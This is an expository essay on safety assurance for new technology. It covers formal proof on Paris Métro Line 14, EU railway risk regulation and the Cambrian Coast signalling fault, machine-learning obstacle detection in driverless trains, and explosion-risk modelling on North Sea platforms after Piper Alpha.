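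Now suppose that a programmer writes an operation that receives a new speed reading $n$ and simply stores it as $v$. The tool generates a proof obligation, a statement that the programmer must prove before the operation counts as correct. Here it says that if the invariant is true before the operation, it is also true afterwards:

$$(v > m \Rightarrow b = \text{on}) \;\Rightarrow\; (n > m \Rightarrow b = \text{on}).$$

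Nobody can prove this, because it is false. A train travelling at 50 km/h under a limit of 60 has its brake off. If the next reading is 70, the operation stores it and leaves the brake off, which breaks the invariant.

The programmer corrects the operation so that it also turns the brake on whenever $n > m$. The proof now has two cases, which cover every possible speed and limit. If $n > m$, the brake is on, as the invariant requires. If $n \le m$, the train is within the limit and the invariant requires nothing.

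The tool also generates an obligation for every other operation, including those the programmer may not have thought of as dangerous. Suppose a train travelling at 70 km/h passes from a section with a limit of 80 km/h into one with a limit of 60 km/h. It is now going too fast without having accelerated. If the operation that updates the limit does not also apply the brake, its proof will fail.

The developer then refines the abstract description in steps, for instance by replacing a mathematical set with a list that a computer can store. Each step has its own proof obligations, and proving them shows that the more detailed version still behaves as the previous one allowed. The last version is close enough to a program that a tool can translate it automatically into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems.

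Line 14 opened in October 1998 with seven stations and trains as little as 85 seconds apart. According to Pelhate, its safety software consisted of 115,000 lines of B, which produced 27,800 proof obligations and 86,000 lines of Ada. The developers proved every obligation. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that software proved more than 90% of them and that people had to work on 8.1%, or about 2,250 proofs.

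Matra used the proofs in place of unit tests (tests of individual pieces of code) on the safety-critical components. RATP carried out a second validation, independent of the supplier and using different methods, which Boulanger and Gallardo (2000) describe in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*. RATP built its own models of the safety functions and ran functional tests on the finished equipment. It looked for situations that must never arise, such as a train passing the point where it had to stop. It also checked that the system did what it was supposed to do, which matters because a train that never releases its emergency brake still satisfies the invariant above.

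In *Météor*, Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999) called the project a successful application of B. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed modification since it entered service, and Pelhate estimated that it cost about the same as conventional software. Most of these judgements come from the operator that promoted the method or from firms that sold it, and nobody built the same system by conventional means for comparison. But a bug that forced a change would have been hard to hide for 18 years on a busy metro line.

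### From Paris to the European standard

The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, dates from 2001. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Railway standards* lists SACEM and Line 14 among the successes the family of standards took into account. For software at the two highest safety levels, EN 50128 "highly recommended" formal methods, as Bonvoisin puts it, but still allowed developers to rely entirely on testing. EN 50716, which succeeded it in 2023, keeps the recommendation and places more emphasis on modelling in general.

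The standard gave proof credibility, but RATP could no longer insist on B, its preferred method. At the start of the 2000s only two signalling suppliers used B, and European procurement law required open competition. RATP therefore asked bidders to prove safety by B or by "another method should it present an equivalent proving capacity", and bidders had to demonstrate that equivalence. This made B an accepted means of compliance under a goal-based rule. By contrast, the British defence ministry had made formal methods compulsory in 1991 and later dropped the requirement.

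Some suppliers responded with semi-formal methods, which use mathematical models but do not prove anything about them. RATP then commissioned tools that could prove properties of software written in other ways, and supplied them to the signalling companies Ansaldo and Thales. In 2010 it began to prove suppliers' finished software itself, using a method called PERF. A tool translates the supplier's code into a formal model, from which RATP's engineers try to prove the safety requirements. Bonvoisin reports that every time RATP has used PERF, it has revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed. This is the best evidence for the value of proof in the whole history, because it comes from repeatedly comparing proof with modern testing on real projects, although RATP is reporting on its own method.

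RATP could do this because it had money, a steady flow of similar projects and a reason to care about the result, since it would have to run the trains for decades. It also had to build up the skills it needed, and until the mid-2000s it struggled to find people who knew formal methods.

### What a proof leaves open

SACEM's developers ran into the problem Littlewood and Strigini described, that a proof is only as good as its specification. Chapront admitted that they did not really know what to specify at first and learned as they went along. Chapront thought a formal specification at the start would have helped only a little. Abrial complained in *Formal Methods: Theory Becoming Practice* that most industrial requirements documents were either almost non-existent or far too verbose, and that somebody usually had to rewrite them before serious modelling could begin.

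Proofs also depend on assumptions about the world outside the program. In the braking example, $v$ is the train's measured speed, which SACEM calculated from the turning of the wheels. If the wheels slide on a wet rail during braking, they turn more slowly than the train is moving. The measured speed can then stay below the limit, so the invariant remains true even though the train is going too fast. To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the wheels, rails and sensors as well as the code. Abrial and others extended B for this purpose into Event-B, which models whole systems. Ter Beek and colleagues report that when the French company ClearSy used Event-B on train control for the New York subway, the work made assumptions about how the parts would behave explicit.

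Track data are a particular source of trouble. Developers usually write one general program and adapt it to each line with tables of distances, gradients and speed limits. Even if the program is correct, a train will stop in the wrong place if the table puts a signal 100 metres from its true position. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, describe this problem on the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico, where the proved software relied on assumptions about the track layout that needed separate checking. They used the ProB tool to check such assumptions automatically. In an early trial, it found all three errors that Siemens had deliberately put into a set of data, as well as a real error that manual review had missed.

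Finally, the proofs did not cover everything in the computer. B could not deal with timing, so SACEM's developers checked by simulation that the software would react fast enough. In GEC Alsthom's later systems, programmers used ordinary methods to write the small operating system that passes data between the hardware and the proved program. The coded processor, on which all of SACEM's calculations depended, was validated only by testing.

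## European rail rules for technology that no code covers

RATP had to convince a committee that the French authorities had set up specifically for SACEM. European railways now have a standing procedure for new technology, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). It sets a common method for assessing the risk of any significant change to a railway, including changes that no existing standard covers. The regulation has applied since May 2015, and the European Commission added numerical targets for electronic systems two months later.

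The organisation making the change, called the proposer, may be a train operator, a track owner, a maintenance company or a manufacturer. It first decides whether the change is significant, based on how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, whether anyone can monitor or reverse it, and whether earlier small changes add up to a large one. Technology that is familiar elsewhere still counts as novel if it is new to the organisation. If the proposer judges a safety-related change not to be significant, it only has to document why, so the proposer decides, at least initially, whether anyone independent will examine the change.

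### One new function by three routes

Suppose a railway wants its trains to choose which doors to open. A beacon on the track signals to the train's computer which side the platform is on, and the computer unlocks the doors on that side. The obvious hazard is that the computer unlocks the wrong side and a passenger steps out onto the track. The railway can use any of three methods to show that this risk is acceptable, and the assessor is not allowed to insist on a particular one.

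A railway can follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that is widely recognised in the rail industry and relevant to the hazard. If a railway standard covers beacon-controlled doors and the railway applies it correctly, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. A code from another industry, such as one for lift doors, needs a justification that the assessor accepts. If the railway departs from the code, for example by using satellite positioning instead of a beacon, it must show that its version is at least as safe.

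The railway can also compare the doors with a reference system, such as similar doors that a neighbouring railway has used for ten years. Those doors qualify if they have proved acceptably safe in use, would still be approved today, and have similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings. The new railway can then take its safety requirements from the older system's analysis or safety record. But if the neighbour's platforms are all on the left and the new line's are on both sides, a wrong beacon message matters much more on the new line. The new railway has to show that its doors are at least as safe despite that difference.

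If neither a code nor a reference system covers the hazard, the railway must estimate the risk explicitly, from how often the doors might open on the wrong side and what would happen when they did. The estimate can be in numbers, words or both. It must reflect every way the system operates, and minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. That last condition is hard to meet for new technology because some facts may be unknown, such as how many passengers would step through a wrongly opened door before noticing that there was no platform.

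### Design targets and the software problem

The 2015 amendment set two targets for failures of electrical and electronic functions. A failure that could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths may occur no more than once in a billion operating hours. If the credible result is an accident that affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours. Once a function meets its target, the proposer does not have to reduce the risk further. Doors opening on the wrong side of a train would probably fall under the ten-million-hour target, and a computer failing to apply the brakes would probably fall under the stricter one.

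If each train in a fleet of 200 runs 5,000 hours a year, the fleet runs a million hours a year. At the limits for doors and brakes, it would have one wrong-side door opening every ten years and one brake failure every thousand years.

The European Commission calls these figures "harmonised design targets". They are the strictest targets that one country can normally demand before accepting equipment approved in another. A country may demand more through a formal national rule if it needs to do so to maintain its existing level of safety. The targets do not apply to purely mechanical equipment or to the railway as a whole. Applying them is not simple, and the European Union Agency for Railways' guide to them (2017) is 139 pages long.

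The proposer may use a less demanding target if a barrier outside the system provides the same level of safety. Suppose a conductor checks the platform side before confirming each door release and catches 99 wrong releases out of 100. The computer could then fail a hundred times as often, or once in 100,000 hours, without increasing the danger to passengers. This works only if the conductor's check does not depend on the computer, for example if the conductor looks out of the window instead of reading the platform side off the computer's display.

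Demonstrating even the less strict target by testing would take 30 million failure-free hours, or 30 years of running the whole fleet. The regulation deals with this by treating random and systematic failures differently. Engineers can calculate the rate of random hardware failures from known component failure rates. A software mistake causes a systematic failure, which the regulation defines as one that recurs under a particular combination of inputs. For systematic failures, the proposer has to show that the developers used safety and quality processes that match the target and come from "commonly acknowledged relevant standards". It does not have to measure how often these failures happen.

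In railway signalling, those standards grade functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest, which corresponds to one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates British rail accidents, describes the development process in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). Developers turn the customer's needs into system requirements, then software requirements, then a design and finally code, checking each stage against the one before. They then test single modules and work up to the whole system.

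A software team that follows the process for SIL 4 has therefore shown only that it worked in the way the industry considers appropriate for a program that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Concluding that the program meets that target means inferring a safe product from a good process, an inference the British defence ministry stopped relying on in 2004. Explicit risk estimation, the route for hazards that no code covers, also still needs a code for the software. This is a serious obstacle when the software itself is of a new kind, but less so for the doors, whose function is new but whose program could be quite ordinary.

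### What the independent assessor can do

Every significant change needs an independent assessor, which the regulation calls an assessment body. The proposer appoints it unless the law already designates one. The assessor may be an outside company, the national safety authority or a department of the proposer's own organisation, provided it is competent and independent enough to gain accreditation or official recognition. It studies the proposer's documents and how the proposer managed safety and quality, then reports on whether the proposer applied the method properly and reached suitable results.

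The assessor has no veto. The proposer decides how to respond to the report, but must justify any disagreement in writing. It then signs a declaration that it has controlled all the identified hazards. Where the change needs official authorisation, the national authority may ask for further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Once one assessor has accepted a system, another may not challenge that acceptance if the system will be used in the same way and under the same conditions. These rules spare manufacturers from proving the same thing in every country, but they rely heavily on the first assessment being thorough.

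### When the specification does not fit

A new train also has to comply with the technical specifications for interoperability, the detailed European rules that allow trains to run across borders. There are 11 of them. Several contain a clause on "innovative solutions", for designs that depart from the specification or that its assessment methods cannot handle. Boussouf, Delrio and Hernández (2021), in *Mitigation of non-compliances with the applicable rules by means of conditions*, quote the version for locomotives and passenger trains, which works as follows:

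1. The manufacturer declares how its design departs from the specification or adds to it, and submits this to the European Commission.
2. The Commission may ask the European Union Agency for Railways for a technical opinion.
3. The Commission gives its own opinion. If it is negative, nobody may use the design.
4. If it is positive, new requirements and a new assessment method go into the specification at its next revision. Until then, the opinion itself is an acceptable means of compliance.

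A single company's request can therefore produce a method that the whole industry may use, but the wait for the revised specification can be long. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), there were only two major rounds of revision between 2016 and 2024.

The clause seems to be used very rarely, but two European Commission opinions under it are easy to find. The first, *Avis de la Commission du 27 juillet 2018* (2018), concerns a request by the French track owner SNCF Réseau to extend an existing rule about how hard a train may press against the overhead wire, so that it would cover speeds up to 360 km/h instead of 320. SNCF Réseau supplied simulations and test measurements, the agency found them sufficient, and the Commission agreed less than six months after the request.

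The other is the European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 16 May 2025 on innovative solution* (2025), which took just over a year. It concerns a wheel shape that the train manufacturer Alstom wanted to use at up to 250 km/h. Train wheels are slightly conical, and too steep a cone makes a fast train sway. Alstom's wheel exceeded the specification's limits on the cone of a new wheel, which dated from 2008. A newer standard tests how the train runs as its wheels wear, which the agency considered more important than their shape when new. The Commission accepted that test on three conditions. The train needs dampers against swaying and a system that detects instability, and it must slow down if either fails. The operator must also monitor wear and ride until the wheels are first reshaped.

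There may have been other cases, because the titles of the European Union Agency for Railways' opinions don't reliably show which ones concern innovative solutions. The agency lists 36 opinions from 2015 to 2021, and none has "innovative solution" in its title. Yet the list includes the opinion on SNCF Réseau's overhead line, whose title refers to a possible revision. In a later list, *Documents & Regulations*, which covers about a year up to January 2025, only the opinion on Alstom's wheels is labelled "innovative solution".

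In both cases engineers had a test they trusted, and the obstacle was an outdated limit in the law. SNCF Réseau extended a known curve by 40 km/h, and Alstom's wheel was already common in Europe. The clause provides for developing an assessment method where none exists, but neither case shows how well that would work.

The digital automatic coupler (DAC) is a harder case. It joins freight wagons without a worker standing between them and connects power and data. The industry wants pioneer trains in commercial service from 2027. *Position for authorisation of locomotives fitted with DAC* (2026), from UNIFE, the association of European rail suppliers, explains why current locomotives could not get approval with the coupler fitted. The equipment adds about two tonnes, takes up space reserved for staff and changes how the locomotive runs. The worst problem is crash protection. The rules require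 a design that withstands a collision at 36 km/h, but experts found that current locomotives with the coupler could withstand no more than 20 km/h, a collision with less than a third of the energy.

UNIFE proposed asking for a derogation, a formal permission not to apply part of a specification. It estimated that the paperwork would take from June 2026 to March 2028, because each country concerned and the Commission would have to agree. A derogation does not waive safety, so the applicant would still need other measures and evidence that they gave equivalent protection. For the running problem, the industry suggested simple routes and a limit of 120 km/h. For crashes, the working group had found no measure it could agree on and was studying past accidents.

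Applicants may be tempted to rely on operating limits in such cases. Boussouf and colleagues, who work for the agency, complained that applicants were using them "to solve every possible non-conformity". The agency generally refuses them where the manufacturer knew of the problem early and could have changed the design. It accepts purely operational limits, such as a speed limit, mainly for problems found late, typically in track tests. An authority can also authorise a vehicle for a limited period, on condition that real use confirms the expected performance. If the applicant does not supply the evidence in time, the authorisation lapses.

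### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian Coast line

The Cambrian lines in Wales have had no trackside signals since 2011. Drivers get their instructions on a screen in the cab through the European Rail Traffic Management System, which Britain was trying out there. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to move and its maximum speed. Signallers enter temporary speed limits on a separate system, GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. In October 2017, seven temporary limits were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

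Shortly after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the radio block centre received a conflicting request from a train and restarted itself as a precaution, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits from the centre's memory, so GEST was supposed to send them again. It did not do so that night, but the signallers' screen still showed every limit as in force, and the signallers let trains resume.

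Three trains ran over the line the next morning without their drivers reporting anything. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h limit near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, but nobody was hurt. Its driver reported that the cab display was wrong, and the signalling staff then discovered that no train was receiving the limits.

RAIB and the supplier reconstructed the fault on a replica in France. One part of the GEST program, the "Operation thread", handled both the upload to the radio block centre and the information for the signallers' screen. It had probably stopped because of a corrupted database entry. The screen then kept showing the last information it had received, which had been correct before the restart. Alarms would sound if the program's communication links failed, but nothing monitored the Operation thread. RAIB could not confirm the corruption, because staff had deleted the database and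 overwritten the logs while restoring the service.

An ordinary test would not have revealed this. After the previous restart, on 27 September, GEST had sent all the limits correctly.

### What the safety justification lacked

The signalling system had to enforce speed limits to SIL 4, but its supplier, Ansaldo STS, had built GEST only to SIL 2. The designers compensated by having signallers compare the limits on the screen with a printed list after each restart, before releasing the trains. The check could work only if the screen showed the limits the radio block centre actually held, retrieved by a path separate from the upload. The signallers were meant to be what the later regulation calls a barrier, but their check depended on the same piece of software as the function they were checking.

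Nobody had written down that the two paths must be independent. The hazard log required the screen to always agree with the radio block centre, but the test assigned to that requirement did not cover a software failure. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain wrote the program. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably never knew the paths had to be independent.

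The project also had no product safety case for GEST, which would have set out what the product could do safely and under what conditions. Instead, Ansaldo relied on the Cambrian version's similarity to the version it was based on, which was for a new French high-speed line from Paris towards Strasbourg. The safety report assessed only the differences between the two. It stated that the French product met its safety requirements, although the French design was not finished.

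Before the French line opened, its engineers moved the temporary limits into memory that survives a restart. They did this for convenience, because maintenance staff at another site managed the limits in France, and the signallers would have had to ask them to check the screen after every restart. The change also happened to remove the danger. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales but considered it unnecessary because the Welsh signallers were already checking the screen.

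### Why the assessment missed it

The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had seen no independent assessment of the French version of GEST, so it raised an observation in its most serious category and asked for one. Ansaldo replied that no product safety case existed because the French national railway, SNCF, had not required one. It sent SNCF's comments on a safety analysis of the entire French signalling system instead. Five of those comments concerned GEST, and the French project had closed them all. Lloyd's Register Rail took this as proof of an independent assessment of the product and closed its observation.

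Network Rail's review panel would have seen more clearly that the project had departed from the normal process if it had kept the observation open. Network Rail, which owns the line and was the customer, had countersigned the safety report. It had hired experienced contractors and set up expert groups, but RAIB found no sign that it had asked them or the assessor to examine the detailed requirements for GEST. RAIB thought Network Rail probably lacked the experience to do so itself. Another body certified the signalling against the European specification, but that specification did not cover GEST. Each organisation could reasonably have believed that another had looked at GEST closely.

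The incident does not show that Regulation 402/2013 failed, because the regulation did not yet apply when the line opened. Its conditions for a reference system would have exposed the weakness if somebody had enforced them. The French system was not proven in use, because it had not opened when Lloyd's Register Rail closed the observation. It was also operated differently, by maintenance staff instead of signallers. The buyers of the Mk3 Chinook had made a similar mistake when they relied on its resemblance to the Dutch helicopters.

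RAIB advised assessors to find out how thorough another body's review was before relying on it. This is in slight tension with the regulation's ban on reopening an accepted assessment. The two are compatible only if the second assessor is free to confirm that the conditions of use are the same, which requires much of the knowledge needed for a fresh assessment.

After the incident, staff at first re-entered the limits by hand after each restart and sent a test train to confirm them. Later they checked the upload on a separate data logger, an independent check that the screen had not provided. RAIB also asked the supplier for a permanent technical fix to SIL 4. The rail regulator closed that recommendation in March 2024, more than six years after the incident, according to Stewart's letter *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2024).

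### Machine learning in driverless trains

Driverless metros can largely keep people and objects off the track, but a driverless train on an open line must detect a person or a fallen tree ahead. Developers hope to do this with machine learning, by training a neural network on large numbers of labelled camera images and other sensor data. The common safety method makes no special provision for such software, so a proposer has to use the same routes as for the doors.

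A code of practice helps only if the industry widely recognises it for this purpose, or if an assessor accepts one from elsewhere. The human driver is the natural reference for a comparison, and the regulation's definition of a system is broad enough to include people. But the proposer would need to know how often drivers fail to see an obstacle in time, in what light and weather, and at what distance. Accident records are a poor source for this because they omit most occasions when a driver missed something and nothing happened.

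That leaves explicit risk estimation, where the rule on systematic failures is hard to satisfy. A network that overlooks people in dark coats at dusk will tend to do so whenever similar images recur, which fits the regulation's definition of a systematic failure. The proposer must show that the developers controlled such failures by a recognised process. The usual process traces each requirement to a piece of design and code, but no line of a trained network's code corresponds to "recognise a person in a dark coat", because that behaviour comes from the training data. Evidence would therefore have to cover how well those data represent the railway line and how the network performs on images it was not trained on. A safety argument based on this evidence could follow AMLAS, the York guidance.

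The EU's AI Act amends the rail interoperability directive from 2 August 2026, according to nlfnorm.cz's *EU legislation on the interoperability of the railway system*. When the Commission writes specifications that cover AI safety components, it must take into account the act's requirements for high-risk AI, which include data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The act does not set a pass mark for any of these, so the specifications would have to, and the Commission's current plan for revising them runs to 2030. In the meantime, a manufacturer whose design departs from a specification could try the innovative solutions clause, but it would need to supply a convincing assessment method, as SNCF Réseau and Alstom did.

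A developer could also start with a less ambitious system and keep a person in charge as a safety barrier. A driver looking through the cab windscreen can catch an obstacle that the network misses. A remote operator might be cheaper, but would need the raw camera picture. If the operator's screen showed only the obstacles the network had detected, the operator would not see a person the network had missed. The signallers in Wales were similarly limited to what GEST's failed program had left on their screens.

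## Explosion risk on North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha

In the 1990s, the British offshore industry found a flaw that affected the safety cases of many platforms at once, whereas the flaw in the Cambrian safety justification affected one product on one railway line. By the end of November 1995, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted safety cases for 225 existing oil and gas installations. Many of these relied on mathematical models to predict how hard a gas explosion would push on a platform's walls. Less than six months later, HSE told every operator to review its cases because full-scale tests had shown that some of the models could badly underestimate the pressure.

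### The disaster and the 1992 regulations

Piper Alpha was a large oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. On the evening of 6 July 1988, its night crew started a pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon, leaked out and ignited. According to *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases* (Brighton, Feamley and Brearley, 1995), the official inquiry found that the explosion involved only 30 to 80 kg of condensate, but broke through into the neighbouring equipment section, or module, and ruptured small pipework there, probably a four-inch condensate line.

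The fire grew and reached the large gas pipelines. Many of the crew waited for rescue in the accommodation block, which filled with smoke. Of the 226 men on board, 165 died, as did two men on a rescue vessel, according to *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988*, a page by the Fire and Blast Information Group (FABIG).

The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cullen, lasted two years and made 106 recommendations, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' (SPE) *Process Safety*. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE, whose new Offshore Safety Division began work in April 1991 (Barrell, 1992). The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in November 1992. Each installation needed a safety case showing that its operator had identified every major accident hazard, evaluated the risks and reduced them as far as was reasonably practicable. Existing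 installations could keep running while HSE assessed their cases, but after 30 November 1995 it was an offence to operate without an accepted case.

A second group of regulations, in 1995, set goals for fire, explosion and emergency response, so operators had to work out for themselves which explosions their walls should withstand.

### How operators calculated the risk

They did this with quantified risk assessment, which estimates how often each kind of accident will happen and how much harm it will do, and adds up the results. One important result concerned the temporary refuge, the protected area where the crew gather and wait to be evacuated. The refuge was a direct response to the deaths in Piper Alpha's accommodation block. The operator had to state how long it would protect people, and accidents that destroyed it sooner were to happen no more than about once in 1,000 years. The ALARP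 duty still applied below that limit.

The following simplified calculation is for an imaginary platform where a blast wall separates the gas equipment from the refuge. It uses a split between leak sizes that Brighton and colleagues give as typical, and the other numbers are invented.

| Step | Small leaks | Medium leaks | Large leaks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks per year | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | Measured, on other platforms |
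| Chance that gas builds up and explodes | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Mostly judged |
| Explosions per year | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | Calculated |
| Chance that an explosion breaks the wall | 0 | 5% | 15% | Explosion model and judgement |
| Wall failures per year | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.00015 | Calculated |

The wall therefore fails about 0.0002 times a year. Suppose the operator judges that the crew would lose their refuge in half of these failures, or 0.0001 times a year. Other accidents, such as oil fires and ship collisions, add an estimated 0.0005. The crew would then lose their refuge about 0.0006 times a year, or once in 1,700 years, so the platform meets the criterion.

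Suppose that a better explosion model predicts much higher pressures, and the chance of breaking the wall rises to 50% for medium leaks and 80% for large ones. Explosions now destroy the refuge about 0.0006 times a year instead of 0.0001. The total rises to 0.0011, or once in 900 years, and the platform fails the test even though nothing on it has changed. Doubling the number of leaks in the first calculation, the only input with much measurement behind it, raises the total only to 0.0007.

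Brighton and colleagues, who worked for HSE and had seen about 250 safety cases, found real assessments just as sensitive. Estimates of delayed ignition involved "an element of guesswork". Some operators assumed that damage to a module would begin at 0.3 bar and be almost complete at 0.6 bar, while others claimed to have evidence that there would be no significant damage below 1 bar. (One bar is about normal atmospheric pressure, and an extra bar puts the weight of roughly ten tonnes on each square metre of wall.) One platform might appear safer than another because of how the risk was calculated.

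Even so, HSE did not insist on the best available model. Brighton and colleagues wrote that safety cases were "not academic exercises in theoretical physics". An operator with a crude model could show that a much higher pressure would hardly change the overall risk. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain number. But safety cases generally did not discuss whether anyone had validated their models, and most risk assessments were not set up to make such checks easy.

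### How a gas explosion builds pressure

A flame moves slowly through still gas. As the gas burns, it heats up and expands, pushing the unburned gas ahead of the flame through the module. The unburned gas becomes turbulent as it flows past pipes, valves and cable trays. When the flame reaches this turbulent gas, it wrinkles, and its larger surface makes it burn faster and push the gas ahead of it harder. This repeats at each row of obstacles, so the flame keeps accelerating.

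Gas expansion alone can produce up to about 8 bar in a closed space, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, and the speed of the flame can add much more. An open side relieves the pressure only if gas can escape through it faster than the flame produces it.

Designers of new platforms had tried to limit explosion pressure by opening up the walls and lining up the large vessels so that gas could flow past them. By 1995 Brighton and colleagues were reporting that these efforts might achieve little in a large processing module, because the small pipes and trays sped up the flame so much. Designers position these parts last, so an early analysis usually included only the large equipment. In one example, a semi-empirical model predicted 0.5 bar, while a later analysis that included the small obstacles predicted 3 bar, with a local peak of 6 bar.

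### What the models rested on

Nobody had set off and measured a gas explosion in a full-size, fully equipped offshore module. The methods for predicting explosions, from simple formulas for vent size to three-dimensional simulations of gas flow, all relied on smaller experiments.

Samuels (1992) describes tests on one-twelfth-scale models of gas platform modules. The tests used ethene, which is more reactive than methane, because a theory of wrinkled flames predicted that ethene at that scale would give roughly the same pressure as methane at full scale. Whether the results were right for a real module therefore depended on the theory. Modellers also compared programs with one another, although agreement between two programs does not show that either is right at a scale where neither has been tested. Catlin (1990) checked a British Gas model called CLICHE against experiments and against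 predictions that the Piper Alpha inquiry had received from a Norwegian program, FLACS.

Some operators also used old methods well outside their range. One popular formula from the 1950s was valid only for light panels that opened at a pressure below 0.02 bar. Owners of mobile drilling rigs applied it to steel bulkheads that would give way at 0.2 to 0.4 bar, at least ten times that limit. The bulkheads were also heavy and would have swung open slowly.

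Experts knew they were extrapolating. A 1992 HSE report, summarised by FABIG in *Explosions in highly congested volumes*, warned that all the prediction methods had "uncertain accuracy" and that most had never had a neutral evaluation. It advised engineers not to rely on a single method where the answer was critical. Tolloczko and Selby (1995), in *Blast and Fire Engineering Project for Topside Structures Phase 2*, report that some experts suggested an error of only 10%, though nobody knew where that figure came from. The paper also notes that each time researchers had moved to larger experiments and recalibrated their models, the predicted pressures had gone up.

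### Explosions at full scale

Tolloczko and Selby worked for the Steel Construction Institute, which managed the project meant to settle the matter. Ten oil and gas companies and HSE paid for it. According to FABIG's *Blast and Fire Engineering for Topside Structures Phase 2*, the project ran from January 1994 to January 1998 and cost £4.4 million, including fire tests. This was a small fraction of the £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion that HSE estimated the industry would spend by the end of 1995 on complying with the safety case regulations.

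At Spadeadam in Cumbria, British Gas built a steel test module designed to withstand 4 bar. It was 25.6 metres long and 8 metres wide and high, and engineers later enlarged it to 28 by 12 metres. For each test they filled it with gas and air and lit the mixture with a single spark. FABIG's *Final Report on the Explosion Test Programme* counts 27 explosions between May 1995 and March 1997.

The first six tests included only obstacles representing large equipment. The engineers then added smaller ones to make the module realistic. The share of the volume filled by obstacles rose from about 7% to between 8% and 10%, but their average diameter fell from 24 cm to 14 cm, so the engineers could see the effect of the small pipework. HSE's guidance page *Explosion Hazard Assessment* lists the large increase in pressure from small obstacles among the effects that the models of the time could not have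 predicted.

To test the models fairly, the organisers also required modellers to submit their predictions before the first explosion, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. The organisers then released some of the measurements, let the modellers recalibrate, and planned to ask them to predict a case whose results they had not seen. A test like this would be useful to an independent assessor of any new technology.

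The tests produced much higher pressures than earlier work had shown, and the models' predictions could vary by several orders of magnitude, according to a summary by Vincent Tam of BP in *Fire & Blast Considerations in the Future Design of Offshore Facilities* (Bucknell, Chakravorty and Smith, 2002). Oil & Gas Journal's *N. Sea operations focus on safety, innovations* (1996) reports that two methods of calculation gave pressures of 0.5 bar and 4.8 bar for one installation. For someone designing a wall, that is the difference between a load equivalent to about five tonnes on each square metre and one of almost fifty.

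### Water spray and more realistic leaks

The tests also pointed to a possible remedy, as spraying water before ignition significantly reduced the high pressures. Platforms already had deluge systems, which spray water on equipment to protect it from fire. In 1997 and 1998, HSE paid for 45 more explosions to study water spray and the removal of walls. Eleven of them tested whether the same set-up gave the same result twice. FABIG describes the 45 explosions in *Explosions in full-scale offshore module geometries*.

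Water spray works best against a fast flame, because the rush of gas ahead of the flame breaks the drops into a fine mist that absorbs heat. It has to start when detectors find gas, before anything ignites. HSE's *Prevention, Control and Mitigation of Explosions* reports that spray does little in a confined space where the flame moves slowly, and that it stirs up the gas, which can make the pressure rise faster at first. Water can also get into electrical equipment and cause a spark, which HSE believes happened in two explosions. Some platforms, including Shearwater and Elgin/Franklin, adopted the method, but an operator still had to show that it would help in the module concerned.

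The early tests were also severe in that they filled the whole module with an ideal mixture of gas and air, whereas a real leak may fill only part of it, unevenly. From 2000 to 2002, sponsors of British and Norwegian researchers funded a further series using realistic leaks, which produced much lower pressures. These results did not show that the old models were right, because the models were also supposed to predict pressures in a full module. HSE also remained unsure whether real leaks would always produce lower pressures, because a high-pressure jet creates its own turbulence.

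According to FABIG's *Blast and Fire Engineering for Topside Structures Phase 3b*, it was generally not practical to build a platform that could survive the worst-case explosion. The operator therefore had to argue that such an explosion was rare, based on the likelihood of leaks, gas clouds and ignition. Better physics had made estimates of an explosion's severity more reliable, but the case for safety now depended more on these likelihoods, which people had to judge.

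HSE worried that designers would concentrate on the predicted probability of a given explosion, which was "highly uncertain", even though the law might require a cheap improvement regardless of the prediction. If extra bracing costs little and makes a wall much stronger, the operator can justify it without knowing whether the explosion is likely once in 1,000 years or once in 100,000.

### What happened to the accepted cases

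On 7 May 1996, a year after the first explosion at Spadeadam and before the tests had finished, HSE wrote to every British offshore operator. Oil & Gas Journal reported that operators had until 31 May to give an initial response. HSE was drawing up a shortlist of platforms that might need changes, mainly older, cramped ones whose safety cases used particular models. Its inspectors would visit the operators of those platforms within three months. HSE also did not want some of the models used for new designs.

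An HSE official said that the existing cases "cannot be rescinded". The regulations required operators to resubmit them every three years, but according to Hansard (1995), the government expected the first revisions only in January 1997, with about 60 a year after that. At that rate the routine cycle would have taken until about the end of the decade to reach every platform, and the letter was a way to avoid that delay.

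HSE had not found any platform that needed to shut down at once, and it expected only a small number to need upgrading. It set no deadline for the work. One company that had sponsored the tests had already strengthened its blast walls, installed more gas detectors and modified its deluge system. An official at the engineering company AEA Technology said in Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. study to target offshore blast risk* (1997) that by February 1997 many operators had finished their reviews and others were still working on them. Dutch operators were doing similar reviews at their own authorities' request.

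HSE could still serve an enforcement notice on a platform with an accepted safety case, under the general health and safety law of 1974. By March 1995, its assessment of cases had led to one such notice. The operator no longer needed HSE's approval to keep running, and HSE could serve a notice only if it found a specific failing on that platform.

### How much confidence acceptance deserved

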